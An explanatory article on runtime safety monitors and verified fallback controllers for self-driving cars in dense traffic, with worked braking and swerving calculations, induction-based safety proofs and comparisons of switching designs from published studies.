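# Runtime safety monitors with fallback controllers for autonomous vehicles in dense traffic

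## What are a runtime monitor and a fallback policy?

A runtime monitor checks, while a machine is running, whether the machine's main controller may stay in charge. A fallback policy is a simple control rule, checked in advance by engineers, that takes over when the monitor's check fails. In a self-driving car, the main controller is the software that plans a path through traffic, and the fallback can be as simple as braking to a stop in the lane. Engineers pair the planning software with a fallback because they can analyse the simple rule thoroughly but the software only in part. The pairing matters most in a car with no human driver to step in. Dense traffic, which can mean closely packed vehicles, crowds of pedestrians, or both, is the hardest setting for it.

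### The software that drives the car

Engineers usually divide driving software into four parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory (a path with a speed at every point), and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second.

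Current systems separate these jobs less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software that drives the company's taxis. One learned encoder fuses the sensor data, and another, built on a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a single decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. Waymo can train all these networks together, but it keeps some intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, in explicit form, partly so that separate onboard software can check the trajectories. If a network went straight from pixels to steering angles, a monitor would need its own perception to get a list of pedestrians to check a path against.

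The main driving software, which the monitor supervises, is called the nominal planner. "Nominal" here means only that it drives in normal operation.

### Why nobody can verify the planner in full

Verifying a system means establishing that it meets its requirements. The central requirement for a nominal planner is that it never steers the car into an avoidable collision, in any scene the car could meet. This is hard to prove for a learned planner, because its output depends on a very large number of trained parameters and the scenes vary with the position, speed and intention of every nearby road user. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on runtime monitors, acknowledge some notable work on provably safe neural-network controllers, but they judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Each retraining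 also produces a new planner that the old proof does not cover.

Testing fills part of the gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without any intervention by its test driver, from which one may infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even this inference is shaky, because a car that fails at random, on average once per million miles, still has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. At the customary 95% confidence level, the test supports only a bound of about three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, and the test result might then no longer hold. In commercial aviation, an "extremely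 improbable" failure is one that occurs about once in a billion flight hours, a rate that no test fleet could demonstrate by flying.

Driving more miles helps, but Waymo concedes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying this because it competes with firms that rely on a single end-to-end network, but the statistical point does not depend on Waymo's statements.

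### What the monitor does, and what it can fall back on

The way out that Hobbs and colleagues describe is to leave the planner unverified and to put something verified between it and the wheels. In a typical version, the nominal planner proposes a command in each control cycle. The monitor takes that command together with the present state of the car and its surroundings, and works out where the command would leave the car a moment later. If the fallback policy could still bring the car to safety from there, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the fallback's command replaces it. (When the planner gets control back is a separate design choice.)

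This procedure does not depend on how the planner chose its command, so a proof about the monitor and the fallback covers any planner, including one installed later. Hobbs and colleagues caution that, although the arrangement raises confidence in a system, developers still need some confidence in the main controller to begin with.

The monitor tests whether the fallback would work, not whether the planner is driving well. It may therefore take control from a planner that is driving safely through a gap, because the fallback would not work from that position. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs of this family and identifies this indirect test as a key source of their conservatism.

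A monitor also checks only the properties that its designers wrote into it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as ones that skipped a required checkpoint or led into a restricted zone. A conventional monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, because a car can skip a checkpoint and still drive safely. The car completed its mission about 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor. When the monitor also checked whether the mission remained feasible, the completion rate rose to 73%.

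A car can carry more than one fallback. The policy library is the finite set of fallback policies from which the monitor can choose, and for a car it usually has four members:

- Brake in lane: the car keeps to its lane and brakes to a halt. This needs a clear stretch ahead and a driver behind who reacts in time.
- Slow and follow: the car drops its speed and keeps a long gap to the vehicle ahead. Tsai and Hariri's fallback, which holds the lane and slows down, is close to this.
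- Pull over: the car moves to the kerb or shoulder and stops there. It needs free space at the edge of the road and a clear way across to it.
- Swerve and stop: the car steers around an obstacle that is too close for braking alone, then halts. It needs an empty patch of road beside the obstacle, and needs it at once.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes supervision that preserves the car's task from supervision that terminates it. If the car slows and follows the vehicle ahead, the passenger still arrives, but late. Pulling over may prevent the passenger from arriving at all, so a monitor that triggers it too readily would make a taxi unreliable.

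Versions of this design are already on the road, though not all follow the standard form. Waymo describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and serves as a "hard backstop". That layer is itself AI-based, and a learned monitor reintroduces some of the verification problem that monitors are meant to avoid. In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network does the core driving while a "parallel classical safety stack" runs beside it. According to NVIDIA, the certified stack does perception as well as planning, so it may detect an object that the network misses.

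### From factory computers to aircraft and cars

The design was first meant for factories and armed forces, which were running outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could halt a plant or worse. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a paradox in this method. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

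Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, lets controllers that behave differently substitute for one another as long as each meets the same basic requirements. An oxygen mask, for example, is a worse way to breathe than a pressurised cabin, but it is enough to keep passengers alive. Sha and colleagues divided a machine's states into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A trusted safety controller is responsible for keeping the machine in a safe operational state. In a demonstration, they invited the audience to put bugs into a control program while it balanced an inverted pendulum, and the bugs could not make the balancing worse.

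Lui Sha later gave the principle its slogan, "using simplicity to control complexity", in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, check that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the check fails or time runs out, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

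Sha argues for checking whether the state that follows a steering command is still within the range that the simple controller can handle, because nobody can quickly check whether the command itself is "correct", as one can with a sorted list. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. It has a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the sophisticated controller should keep the plane within the region where the secondary one can stabilize it.

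The best-known rescue by a runtime monitor also comes from aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a monitor that the jets had carried for under two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the pilot was the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, note that the F-16 system has only one recovery manoeuvre, while its counterpart for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine. The standards body ASTM has since published a standard for such monitors in unmanned aircraft that allows several recovery functions side by side.

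Moving from aircraft to cars changes the problem in two ways. The F-16 carries a digital map of the terrain, which does not move, but no map can show where a pedestrian will go. Cars also have an advantage, which most of their fallbacks rely on, in that they can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft in flight can at best circle in a safe place.

### A car at 8 metres per second

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) on a city street. Its fallback is to brake firmly in its lane, at 6 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.3 s after the decision to brake. With speed v, delay t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a) and the stopping time is t + v/a.

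| | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 m | 0.3 s |
| Braking | 8² / (2 × 6) ≈ 5.3 m | 8 / 6 ≈ 1.3 s |
| Total | about 7.7 m | about 1.6 s |

The squared term means that speed is expensive. At 16 m/s the same car needs about 26 m, more than three times as far.

A state is a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, mainly positions and speeds. A safe set is a set of states from which a known policy can avoid collision indefinitely, under stated assumptions. A car travelling at 8 m/s, 10 m behind a parked truck, is in the safe set for full braking. At the same speed but 7 m away, it is outside that set because it would hit the truck at about 3 m/s even under full braking.

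An invariant set is a set of states in which a controller can keep the car indefinitely once the car enters it. For example, a stopped car with its brakes on stays stopped, so the stopped states form an invariant set. These states are safe only if nobody drives into the car. Conditions like this on other road users, including limits on how fast they move and which rules they break, are called the behaviour assumptions of a safety guarantee.

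The recoverable set of a fallback policy contains the states from which that policy reaches a safe set without a collision. If the safe set for the example car is standing still and all obstacles are fixed, the recoverable set contains every state at 8 m/s with more than 7.7 m of clear lane ahead. A monitor can test whether the current state is in the recoverable set by running a rollout, which simulates the policy from that state for a few seconds. Engineers then need to prove safety only for the small safe set and can leave the rest to onboard simulation. A car outside one policy's recoverable set may still avoid a crash, for example by swerving when it can't brake in time.

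A reachable set contains every position that another road user could occupy at a given time under the assumed limits on motion. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, they could be anywhere within a little over 3 m of their starting position by the time the example car has stopped.

The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a safe stop on the road shoulder. Despite the name, the stop need not be the option with the lowest risk. A car that halts in a live lane just beyond a bend has reached a stable stop, but driving slowly to the next lay-by might have endangered fewer people. Many proofs that a safe stop will remain available depend on other road users behaving as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules, and Zheng and colleagues warn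 that when they do not, the fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a collision. Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying put. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her along as it moved towards the kerb.

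## How does the monitor decide when to switch and when to switch back?

The monitor checks whether the fallback would still work if the planner kept driving a little longer, because switching only after danger appears would be too late.

### One monitoring cycle

Most designs repeat the same cycle many times a second:

1. The nominal planner proposes a command or a trajectory.
2. The monitor simulates the car following this proposal for a short stretch, often a single control interval, and then following the fallback until the car reaches a safe set, such as standing still.
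3. The monitor predicts which parts of the road other road users could occupy at each moment of the simulation, and checks whether the car would overlap with any of them.
4. If the car stays clear and ends in the safe set, the monitor stores the whole plan in place of the old one and lets the planner drive the first stretch.
5. If the check fails or runs out of time, the monitor throws the new plan away and the car follows the one already in store.

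*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a cycle of this kind is safe. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) The proof uses a permanently safe command sequence, which is a list of commands that keeps the machine safe at every step and continues to do so if the machine repeats the last command forever. For a car, the last command could be to hold the brakes.

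The proof is by induction. The car starts with a permanently safe plan, because it is parked and can stay parked. Suppose it has such a plan at some later cycle. If the monitor accepts a new plan, that plan is permanently safe because it passed the check. If the monitor rejects the new plan, the rest of the old one is still permanently safe, because the car has only used up its first command. Either way, the car has a permanently safe plan at the next cycle.

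This argument holds regardless of where the plans come from. The monitor checks each plan the fallback controller produces, so Mehmood and colleagues leave even that controller unverified. In one of their simulations, imperfect neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

A monitor that rejects every plan also satisfies the theorem, but the car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem that gives three conditions under which the planner keeps control throughout. The planner's commands must always leave some safe plan available, the fallback controller must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. Real systems fall short of all three conditions to some degree, and each shortfall causes unnecessary interventions.

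### The cycle in numbers

The car from the earlier example travels at 8 m/s and needs 7.7 m to stop. It is heading for a parked truck that the planner has not detected, so the planner proposes to hold the car's speed. The monitor runs every 0.1 s, so each new plan consists of 0.8 m of ordinary driving followed by the 7.7 m stop, and needs about 8.5 m of road.

| Time | Gap to truck | Road needed | Result |
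|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10.0 m | 8.5 m | Accept: the plan would stop the car 1.5 m short |
| 0.1 s | 9.2 m | 8.5 m | Accept: the plan would stop the car 0.7 m short |
| 0.2 s | 8.4 m | 8.5 m | Reject: the car follows the plan from 0.1 s |

The plan stored at 0.1 s was one interval of ordinary driving, now over, followed by braking. Braking from here takes 7.7 m and stops the car about 0.7 m from the truck.

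In the simulation, a truck stays where it is but a pedestrian's reachable set grows, so someone standing near the kerb can cause the monitor to reject a plan even if they never step into the road.

### The recoverable set, formally

The check in the table tests whether the car will still be in the fallback's recoverable set one interval from now. Kim and colleagues define this set for a fallback policy and a time horizon T:

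R(T) = { x in C : φ(t, x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in S₀ }

Here x is the present state, C is the set of collision-free states, S₀ is the safe set, and φ(t, x) is the state the car reaches after t seconds if it starts in x and follows the fallback. Kim and colleagues also require the fallback to keep the car in S₀ once it is there. R(T) is then itself an invariant set, because a car inside it can always stay inside by following the fallback.

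For the example car and a fixed obstacle, a state is a gap d and a speed v. It is recoverable if d is greater than 0.3v + v²/12, provided the horizon T is long enough. A horizon of one second would exclude every state at 8 m/s, because the car needs 1.6 s to stop. A longer horizon makes the set of recoverable states larger, but it requires more computation and relies on predictions further into the future.

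### Three designs compared

Kim and colleagues compare three ways of using a fallback in this check.

The worked example uses model predictive shielding, which tests a single plan in which the planner drives for one more interval and then the fallback takes over. If the plan fails the test, the fallback takes over immediately.

Suppose the planner has detected the truck and plans to steer around it through an empty lane. Model predictive shielding still brakes at 8.4 m, because after one more interval the car could no longer stop in its own lane. Gatekeeper, the second design, tests many switching times and keeps the latest one that is safe. If it finds that the planner can drive for two more seconds, until the car is in the next lane, and that the fallback could brake safely there, it leaves the planner in control. Gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, because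 the one switching time that shielding tests is among those gatekeeper tests.

The third design, the backup control barrier function, adjusts the planner's command continuously instead of switching controllers. It simulates the fallback from the present state and records the smallest safety margin during that simulation. In the truck example, this is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The margin may shrink only at a limited rate, which falls to zero as the margin does. In each cycle an optimiser looks for the command closest to the planner's that respects this limit. If the limit in m/s is twice the margin in metres, a car approaching the truck at 8 m/s reaches the limit when the margin is 4 m and the gap is 11.7 m. The design then begins to slow the car, earlier and more gently than the other two would.

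Kim and colleagues ran all three in simulation. In the first test, a robot had to get through a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to retreat into a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear highway lane with another vehicle in the lane beside it, and the fallback was to move to an empty lane further over.

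| Design | What it computes | When it intervenes | Planner's command kept, corridor | Planner's command kept, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | The nearest command that keeps the fallback's margin from shrinking too fast | When the margin shrinks too fast | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | Whether the fallback works after one more interval | When it does not | 55.3% | 67.5% |
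| Gatekeeper | The longest time the planner can drive before a fallback that works | When no such time exists | 87.5% | 100% |

In the corridor, the first two designs kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once, then left the pocket and got through. On the highway, the first two designs triggered lane changes that the car did not need.

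These results come from only five runs per scenario, and the corridor suits gatekeeper because the obstacle moved steadily, so a search over ten seconds of planner driving could rely on its predictions. If the monitor has to allow for everything other road users might do, long stretches of planner driving will fail the check more often and gatekeeper's advantage will shrink. Kim and colleagues note that with a short search horizon, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. Computing time is less of a problem, since testing the switching times in parallel cut the average in the corridor from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds.

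### Fail-safe trajectories and the last moment to react

So far the fallback has been a fixed rule. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff instead compute a new emergency manoeuvre in every cycle and attach it to the planner's trajectory at the latest possible point.

They call this point the time-to-react, the last moment along the planned trajectory at which a collision-free escape is still guaranteed to exist. For the car approaching the truck from 10 m, with braking as the only escape, it comes after (10 − 7.7) / 8 ≈ 0.28 s. The monitor in the table acted at 0.2 s because it could only act at whole tenths of a second.

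The nominal planner aims for a comfortable trajectory and assumes that other road users will do the most likely thing. Pek and Althoff's software then predicts every legal movement they could make and finds the time-to-react against all of them. It keeps the planned trajectory up to that point and appends a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe set. The car may drive only the combined trajectory, and only after it has been verified. While the car drives the planned part, the software prepares the next combination. If that fails, the car continues into the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

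The software tries braking first, because passengers tend to prefer it, and plans a swerve only if braking cannot avoid the collision. It plans the motion along the road before the motion across it. This turns one hard problem into two convex ones, which a solver can handle quickly without getting stuck on a poor solution. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios that Pek and Althoff describe in detail, out of 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series.

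The first scenario used a "malicious" planner, which chose random target speeds and weaved from side to side. It drove the BMW towards a foam car at about 10 m/s without reacting. The fail-safe trajectory took over at the time-to-react, seven seconds into the plan, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the foam car. The test illustrates the induction on a real road, since the proof does not depend on how the planner behaves.

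In the second scenario, the researchers inserted a simulated vehicle into the BMW's picture of its surroundings. The simulated vehicle cut in from the next lane and braked hard while the BMW was travelling at 12.6 m/s. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². Swerving was still possible one planning step, or a quarter of a second, after braking was no longer enough.

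For the third scenario the researchers placed a foam pedestrian near the edge of the lane and simulated its step into the road at 1.5 m/s. The BMW was travelling at 12.2 m/s. It swerved into the left lane, passed the dummy and braked to a halt, reaching 4.8 m/s² sideways, the highest value in any of the experiments. Pek and Althoff had timed the step to coincide with the time-to-react so that the car would have to swerve. The test therefore shows that a car can carry out such a manoeuvre when the next lane is free, but gives no idea of how often a real street would offer that lane. (They studied interventions in ordinary traffic separately, with recordings from a 17 km drive.)

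Acting at the last moment keeps interventions rare, but it leaves little room for error. In the truck example, the car stops with 0.7 m to spare. If the brakes took 0.4 s to respond instead of 0.3 s, the car would travel another 0.8 m and hit the truck at a little over 1 m/s. Genin, Dietrich and colleagues also use a late threshold in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*. Their fallback takes over only in a "critical state", when only a restricted set of actions can still guarantee that the car will be able to avoid collisions. Their proof allows for uncertainty in how the car and the obstacles move. They report significantly fewer collisions in demanding simulations, and they also tested the system on a one-fifth-scale vehicle.

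### Learned planners and second attempts

Simplex-Drive applies the scheme to a planner trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from a reward signal. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) paired this planner with a fallback that chooses a velocity outside every velocity obstacle. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if another vehicle kept its own velocity. A verified manager switches control between the two controllers. Chen and colleagues tested the system on a simulated lane change among closely packed vehicles and report that the car stayed safe without losing performance, even when the learned planner strayed towards unsafe states.

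The conventional monitor in Tsai and Hariri's mission tests was adapted from this design. It triggered the fallback an average of 1.38 times per run. Each step took 12.2 milliseconds, the longest of the six set-ups they compared but still fast enough for a monitor that runs every 50 or 100 milliseconds. The low number of interventions is weak evidence about safety, because the faulty commands in those tests seldom put the car in danger.

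The monitor can avoid some switches by giving the planner a second attempt. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that responds to an unsafe plan by sending the planner the constraints the plan broke, such as an obstacle it missed. The planner then computes a new plan, which has to pass the same check as the first. The guarantee still holds because the verified fallback takes over if the new plan also fails. The design's predecessor could only respond with a full stop, so a single missed obstacle would have halted the car even if the planner could easily have driven around it. A second attempt takes time, however, so the monitor has to start the exchange before the last moment to react.

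### Switching back

In many early designs, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues criticise this in *Dynamic Simplex* (2023) because the danger often passes within seconds, after which the car drives slowly or stays stopped for no reason.

The simplest way to switch back is to keep running the monitor's usual check. Mehmood and colleagues return control to the main controller as soon as one of its plans passes, and Pek and Althoff's car resumes normal driving in the same way. The safety argument by induction still holds because every accepted plan comes with its own fallback.

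Switching back to the planner can be safe but still make the car drive badly. In the truck example, the planner still hasn't detected the truck while the car is braking for it. Once the car slows to about 1.6 m/s, it needs so little road to stop that a plan to drive on passes the check again. The planner takes over and accelerates, and a fraction of a second later the monitor returns control to the fallback controller. As this repeats, the car would creep towards the truck in jerks. It would never hit the truck, but the passengers would be uncomfortable and a driver behind would struggle to predict what the car would do next.

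Engineers prevent rapid switching between controllers with hysteresis, which means the main controller must meet a stricter condition to regain control than to keep it. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used a waiting period, or dwell time, on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The main controller regained control only after its proposals had been safe for 30 control periods, or 1.5 s.

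Whether such a wait is acceptable depends on the fallback. Musau and colleagues' fallback steered around obstacles and kept the car moving. If the fallback instead brakes in lane, a car travelling at 8 m/s will have almost stopped after 1.5 s, so the same rule would turn nearly every false alarm into a full stop in traffic.

A fixed wait also gives no information about whether the planner can handle the road ahead. With a blocked camera, the planner may do well on an empty stretch and fail at the next junction. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the two switches separately. The switch to the fallback is urgent, so it has to be quick and can look only a short way ahead. The decision to switch back can take longer and look further ahead, because the fallback is driving the car in the meantime.

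In Dynamic Simplex, a neural network decides when to switch to the fallback, using estimates of each controller's speed and likelihood of collision. Luo and colleagues trained it on 111,800 simulated drives with each controller. To decide when to switch back, the software runs a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the trip with different weather, traffic and sensor faults, and compares the results of switching now with those of waiting. The search penalizes repeated switching, but the penalty applies only to the return decision, so it can never delay a switch to the fallback. Fixed rules also forbid switching back at intersections, at roundabouts and during lane changes.

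Luo and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. They compared it with a version that also switched both ways but looked only one step ahead. The table shows the total number of runs in which the car failed to complete the track.

| Return decision | No camera fault | Intermittent fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 3 of 120 | 21 of 120 | 33 of 120 |
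| Tree search | 1 of 120 | 3 of 120 | 6 of 120 |

Looking ahead made a large difference when the cameras failed, but little when they worked. It also saved time on the freeway track without faults, where the median trip took 362 s, compared with 427 s with the one-step rule and 565 s with a design that never switched back. The learned planner alone took 291 s there but had more collisions.

On a suburban track, the fallback controller finished none of its 30 runs when it drove alone. The design that could not switch back also finished none of its 30, whereas both designs that could switch back completed every run when the cameras worked. Staying with the fallback is therefore the cautious choice only if the fallback can handle the road ahead.

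With 500 simulated continuations, a return decision took an average of 0.94 s on a powerful desktop computer, and the car switched 5.42 times per trip. Raising the number to 2,000 reduced the switches to 3.33 per trip, but each decision took 3 s and the trips became longer. Even 0.94 s would be far too slow for switching to the fallback, because a car at 8 m/s travels 7.5 m in that time, nearly its whole stopping distance.

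Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data-driven method is not verifiable, so it lacks the guarantee that the induction gives. But they designed the first switch so that engineers can add a verified check to it. The same check could be applied to the switch back, so that the planner regains control only if its plan passes and the tree search also favours the change.

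## What does a set of several fallback policies gain over a single one?

A monitor with one fallback has to take control when that fallback is about to stop working, while a monitor with several can leave the planner in charge until the last of them is about to fail. A theorem guarantees that adding a policy never makes things worse, but it doesn't show how much the policy helps.

### Adding a policy never shrinks the certified region

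Suppose a car has fallback policies π₁ to πₙ. Each πᵢ comes with an invariant set Sᵢ of collision-free states in which it can keep the car forever. The union of these sets, meaning every state that belongs to at least one of them, is then also invariant:

1. Take any state in the union. It belongs to some Sᵢ.
2. If the car follows πᵢ from that state, it stays in Sᵢ.
3. Sᵢ is part of the union, so the car stays in the union and never collides.

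*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this fact. The fact applies directly to a policy library, because the recoverable set of each fallback is invariant. The library's certified region is the union of these sets, so a new policy can only add states to it. A poor policy does no harm, since the states in which it fails are not in its set. But if a policy's check is faulty and the monitor wrongly predicts that a swerve will work, it may accept a state from which no policy works, so engineers have to verify every policy they add.

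The proof also allows the car to switch partway from fallback π₁ to π₂ whenever its current state is in S₂. A car that kept switching would never collide, but it might take a long time to stop.

A car can stay in the union of S₁ and S₂, but it may not be able to stay in their intersection. If it starts in both sets, π₁ keeps it in S₁ but may take it out of S₂, and π₂ keeps it in S₂ but may take it out of S₁. This matters when the car has more than one road user to avoid.

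### When swerving adds something to braking

How much a second policy adds depends on the first. Take a library of two policies, braking and swerving, and a stationary obstacle ahead. A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. A car that accelerates sideways at rate a takes √(2y/a) seconds to move over by y metres, and in that time it travels v√(2y/a) forwards. The braking distance grows with the square of speed and the swerving distance only in proportion to it, so swerving wins at high speed. The two are equal when

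v = 2b√(2y/a)

With b = 6 m/s², a = 4 m/s² and a sideways shift of 1.5 m, this gives 12 × √0.75 ≈ 10.4 m/s, or about 37 km/h.

| Speed | Braking distance | Swerving distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.8 m | 2.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.1 m | 4.3 m |
| 8 m/s | 5.3 m | 6.9 m |
| 10.4 m/s | 9.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 14 m/s | 16.3 m | 12.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 17.3 m |

A reaction delay adds the same distance to both columns, so it does not move the crossing point.

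Below 10.4 m/s, a car with room to swerve around this obstacle also has room to stop, so adding the swerve to braking does not enlarge the recoverable set. At 20 m/s, swerving needs 16 m less room than stopping. Consistent with this, Pek and Althoff's test car braked at about 10 m/s and swerved in both tests above 12 m/s, though one of those tests was set up to force a swerve.

The formula underestimates the distance a swerve needs because it ignores the time the car takes to build up sideways acceleration and the road it needs to straighten up and stop afterwards. At walking pace, the car also can't reach the assumed sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². A car with a turning radius of 5.5 m accelerates sideways at v²/5.5, which reaches 4 m/s² only at about 4.7 m/s. At 3 m/s, the sideways shift therefore takes nearly 4 m instead of 2.6 m. For a car moving slowly through a crowd of pedestrians,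 being able to steer around someone who is standing still adds very little to being able to brake.

The crossing point depends on conditions. It falls to 6 m/s if the obstacle only just overlaps the car's path, so that a shift of half a metre is enough, and to about 7.3 m/s on a slippery road that halves both b and a. The calculation leaves out traffic behind the car. If a van is following too closely, hard braking may fail at a speed where it would otherwise be the better choice.

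### One policy has to work against everyone

Suppose the car is travelling at 14 m/s and a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead. With a delay of 0.3 s, the car needs 20.5 m to stop but only 16.3 m to swerve. A cyclist is in the lane to the left, and a van is parked to the right.

| Policy | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Collision | Clear | Clear |
| Swerve left | Clear | Collision | Clear |
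| Swerve right | Clear | Clear | Collision |

Every column contains at least one policy that works, so the car could avoid any one of the three obstacles if the other two were absent. But no policy works in every column. A monitor that checked separately whether each obstacle could be avoided would pass this state, and the car would then hit something whichever policy it chose.

The correct test is whether at least one policy avoids every road user. The car is not safe if each road user is avoided by some policy but no single policy avoids them all. Uzun and Daş (2026) state the same requirement for individual commands in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, where several safety conditions are compatible only if, in each state, a single command within the machine's limits satisfies all of them.

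A pedestrian standing in the middle of the road might step to either side. The car could avoid either step by swerving, but it may have to commit before it detects which way the pedestrian is going, so one policy has to cover both possibilities. That policy may observe first and then react, as long as the rollout includes the observation time.

Each fallback policy added to the set might be one that stays clear of every road user, whereas each additional road user can only reduce the number of policies that do.

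### Why averaging two policies fails

Some control methods mix commands, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. This works badly when two fallback policies steer around an obstacle on opposite sides. If one accelerates the car to the left at 4 m/s² and the other to the right at 4 m/s², an equal mixture cancels out and the car drives straight into the obstacle. A mixture of three parts left to one part right is also risky, because the net acceleration is only 2 m/s² to the left, and at 14 m/s the car needs 17.1 m to clear the obstacle instead of 12.1 m.

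Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers*, use the example of a truck that can change to the lane on either side to warn that naively mixing manoeuvres may produce an unsafe command. Switching between policies differs from mixing them because the monitor checks each switch. A car approaching an obstacle can alternate between swerving left and swerving right while both are possible, but at some point the check rejects any further switch and the car has to stay with one.

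Mixing is acceptable in two situations. The first is mixing the operator's command with a single fallback, as Singletary and colleagues do. The fallback's share rises as the safety margin shrinks and reaches full control at zero margin, so the usual guarantee applies. The second is mixing several fallbacks while the system is well inside the certified region, as Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) do in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*. Once the margin falls to a set threshold, their controller switches to one fallback that still works from there and uses only that one until the margin recovers.

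### Running policies in sequence

Two policies that each fail alone may succeed in sequence. Suppose a car at 14 m/s is 14 m from an obstacle when its controls take effect. The next lane is free for 35 m and then blocked by a queue of stopped cars. Braking takes 16.3 m, so the car would hit the obstacle if it only braked. If it only swerved, it would hit the queue. If it swerves over 12.1 m and then brakes over 16.3 m, it stops after 28.4 m, 6.6 m short of the queue. The "swerve and stop" policy in the usual library is such a sequence.

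The general construction works backwards. Engineers first find the recoverable set for braking, then use that set instead of the stopped states as the target for the swerve. The swerve then only has to bring the car to a state from which braking can stop it safely.

Singletary and colleagues use this idea to let a heavy truck follow lighter cars more closely. The truck cannot stop as quickly as they can, so with braking as its only fallback it has to leave a long gap. If it can change lanes first and then stop, a shorter gap is enough, provided that the other lane is empty. They also prove that putting a manoeuvre in front of a fallback never shrinks the certified region, because the controller may skip the manoeuvre or perform only the last part of it. (Their theorem describes the region as strictly larger, but the proof shows only that it is no smaller.)

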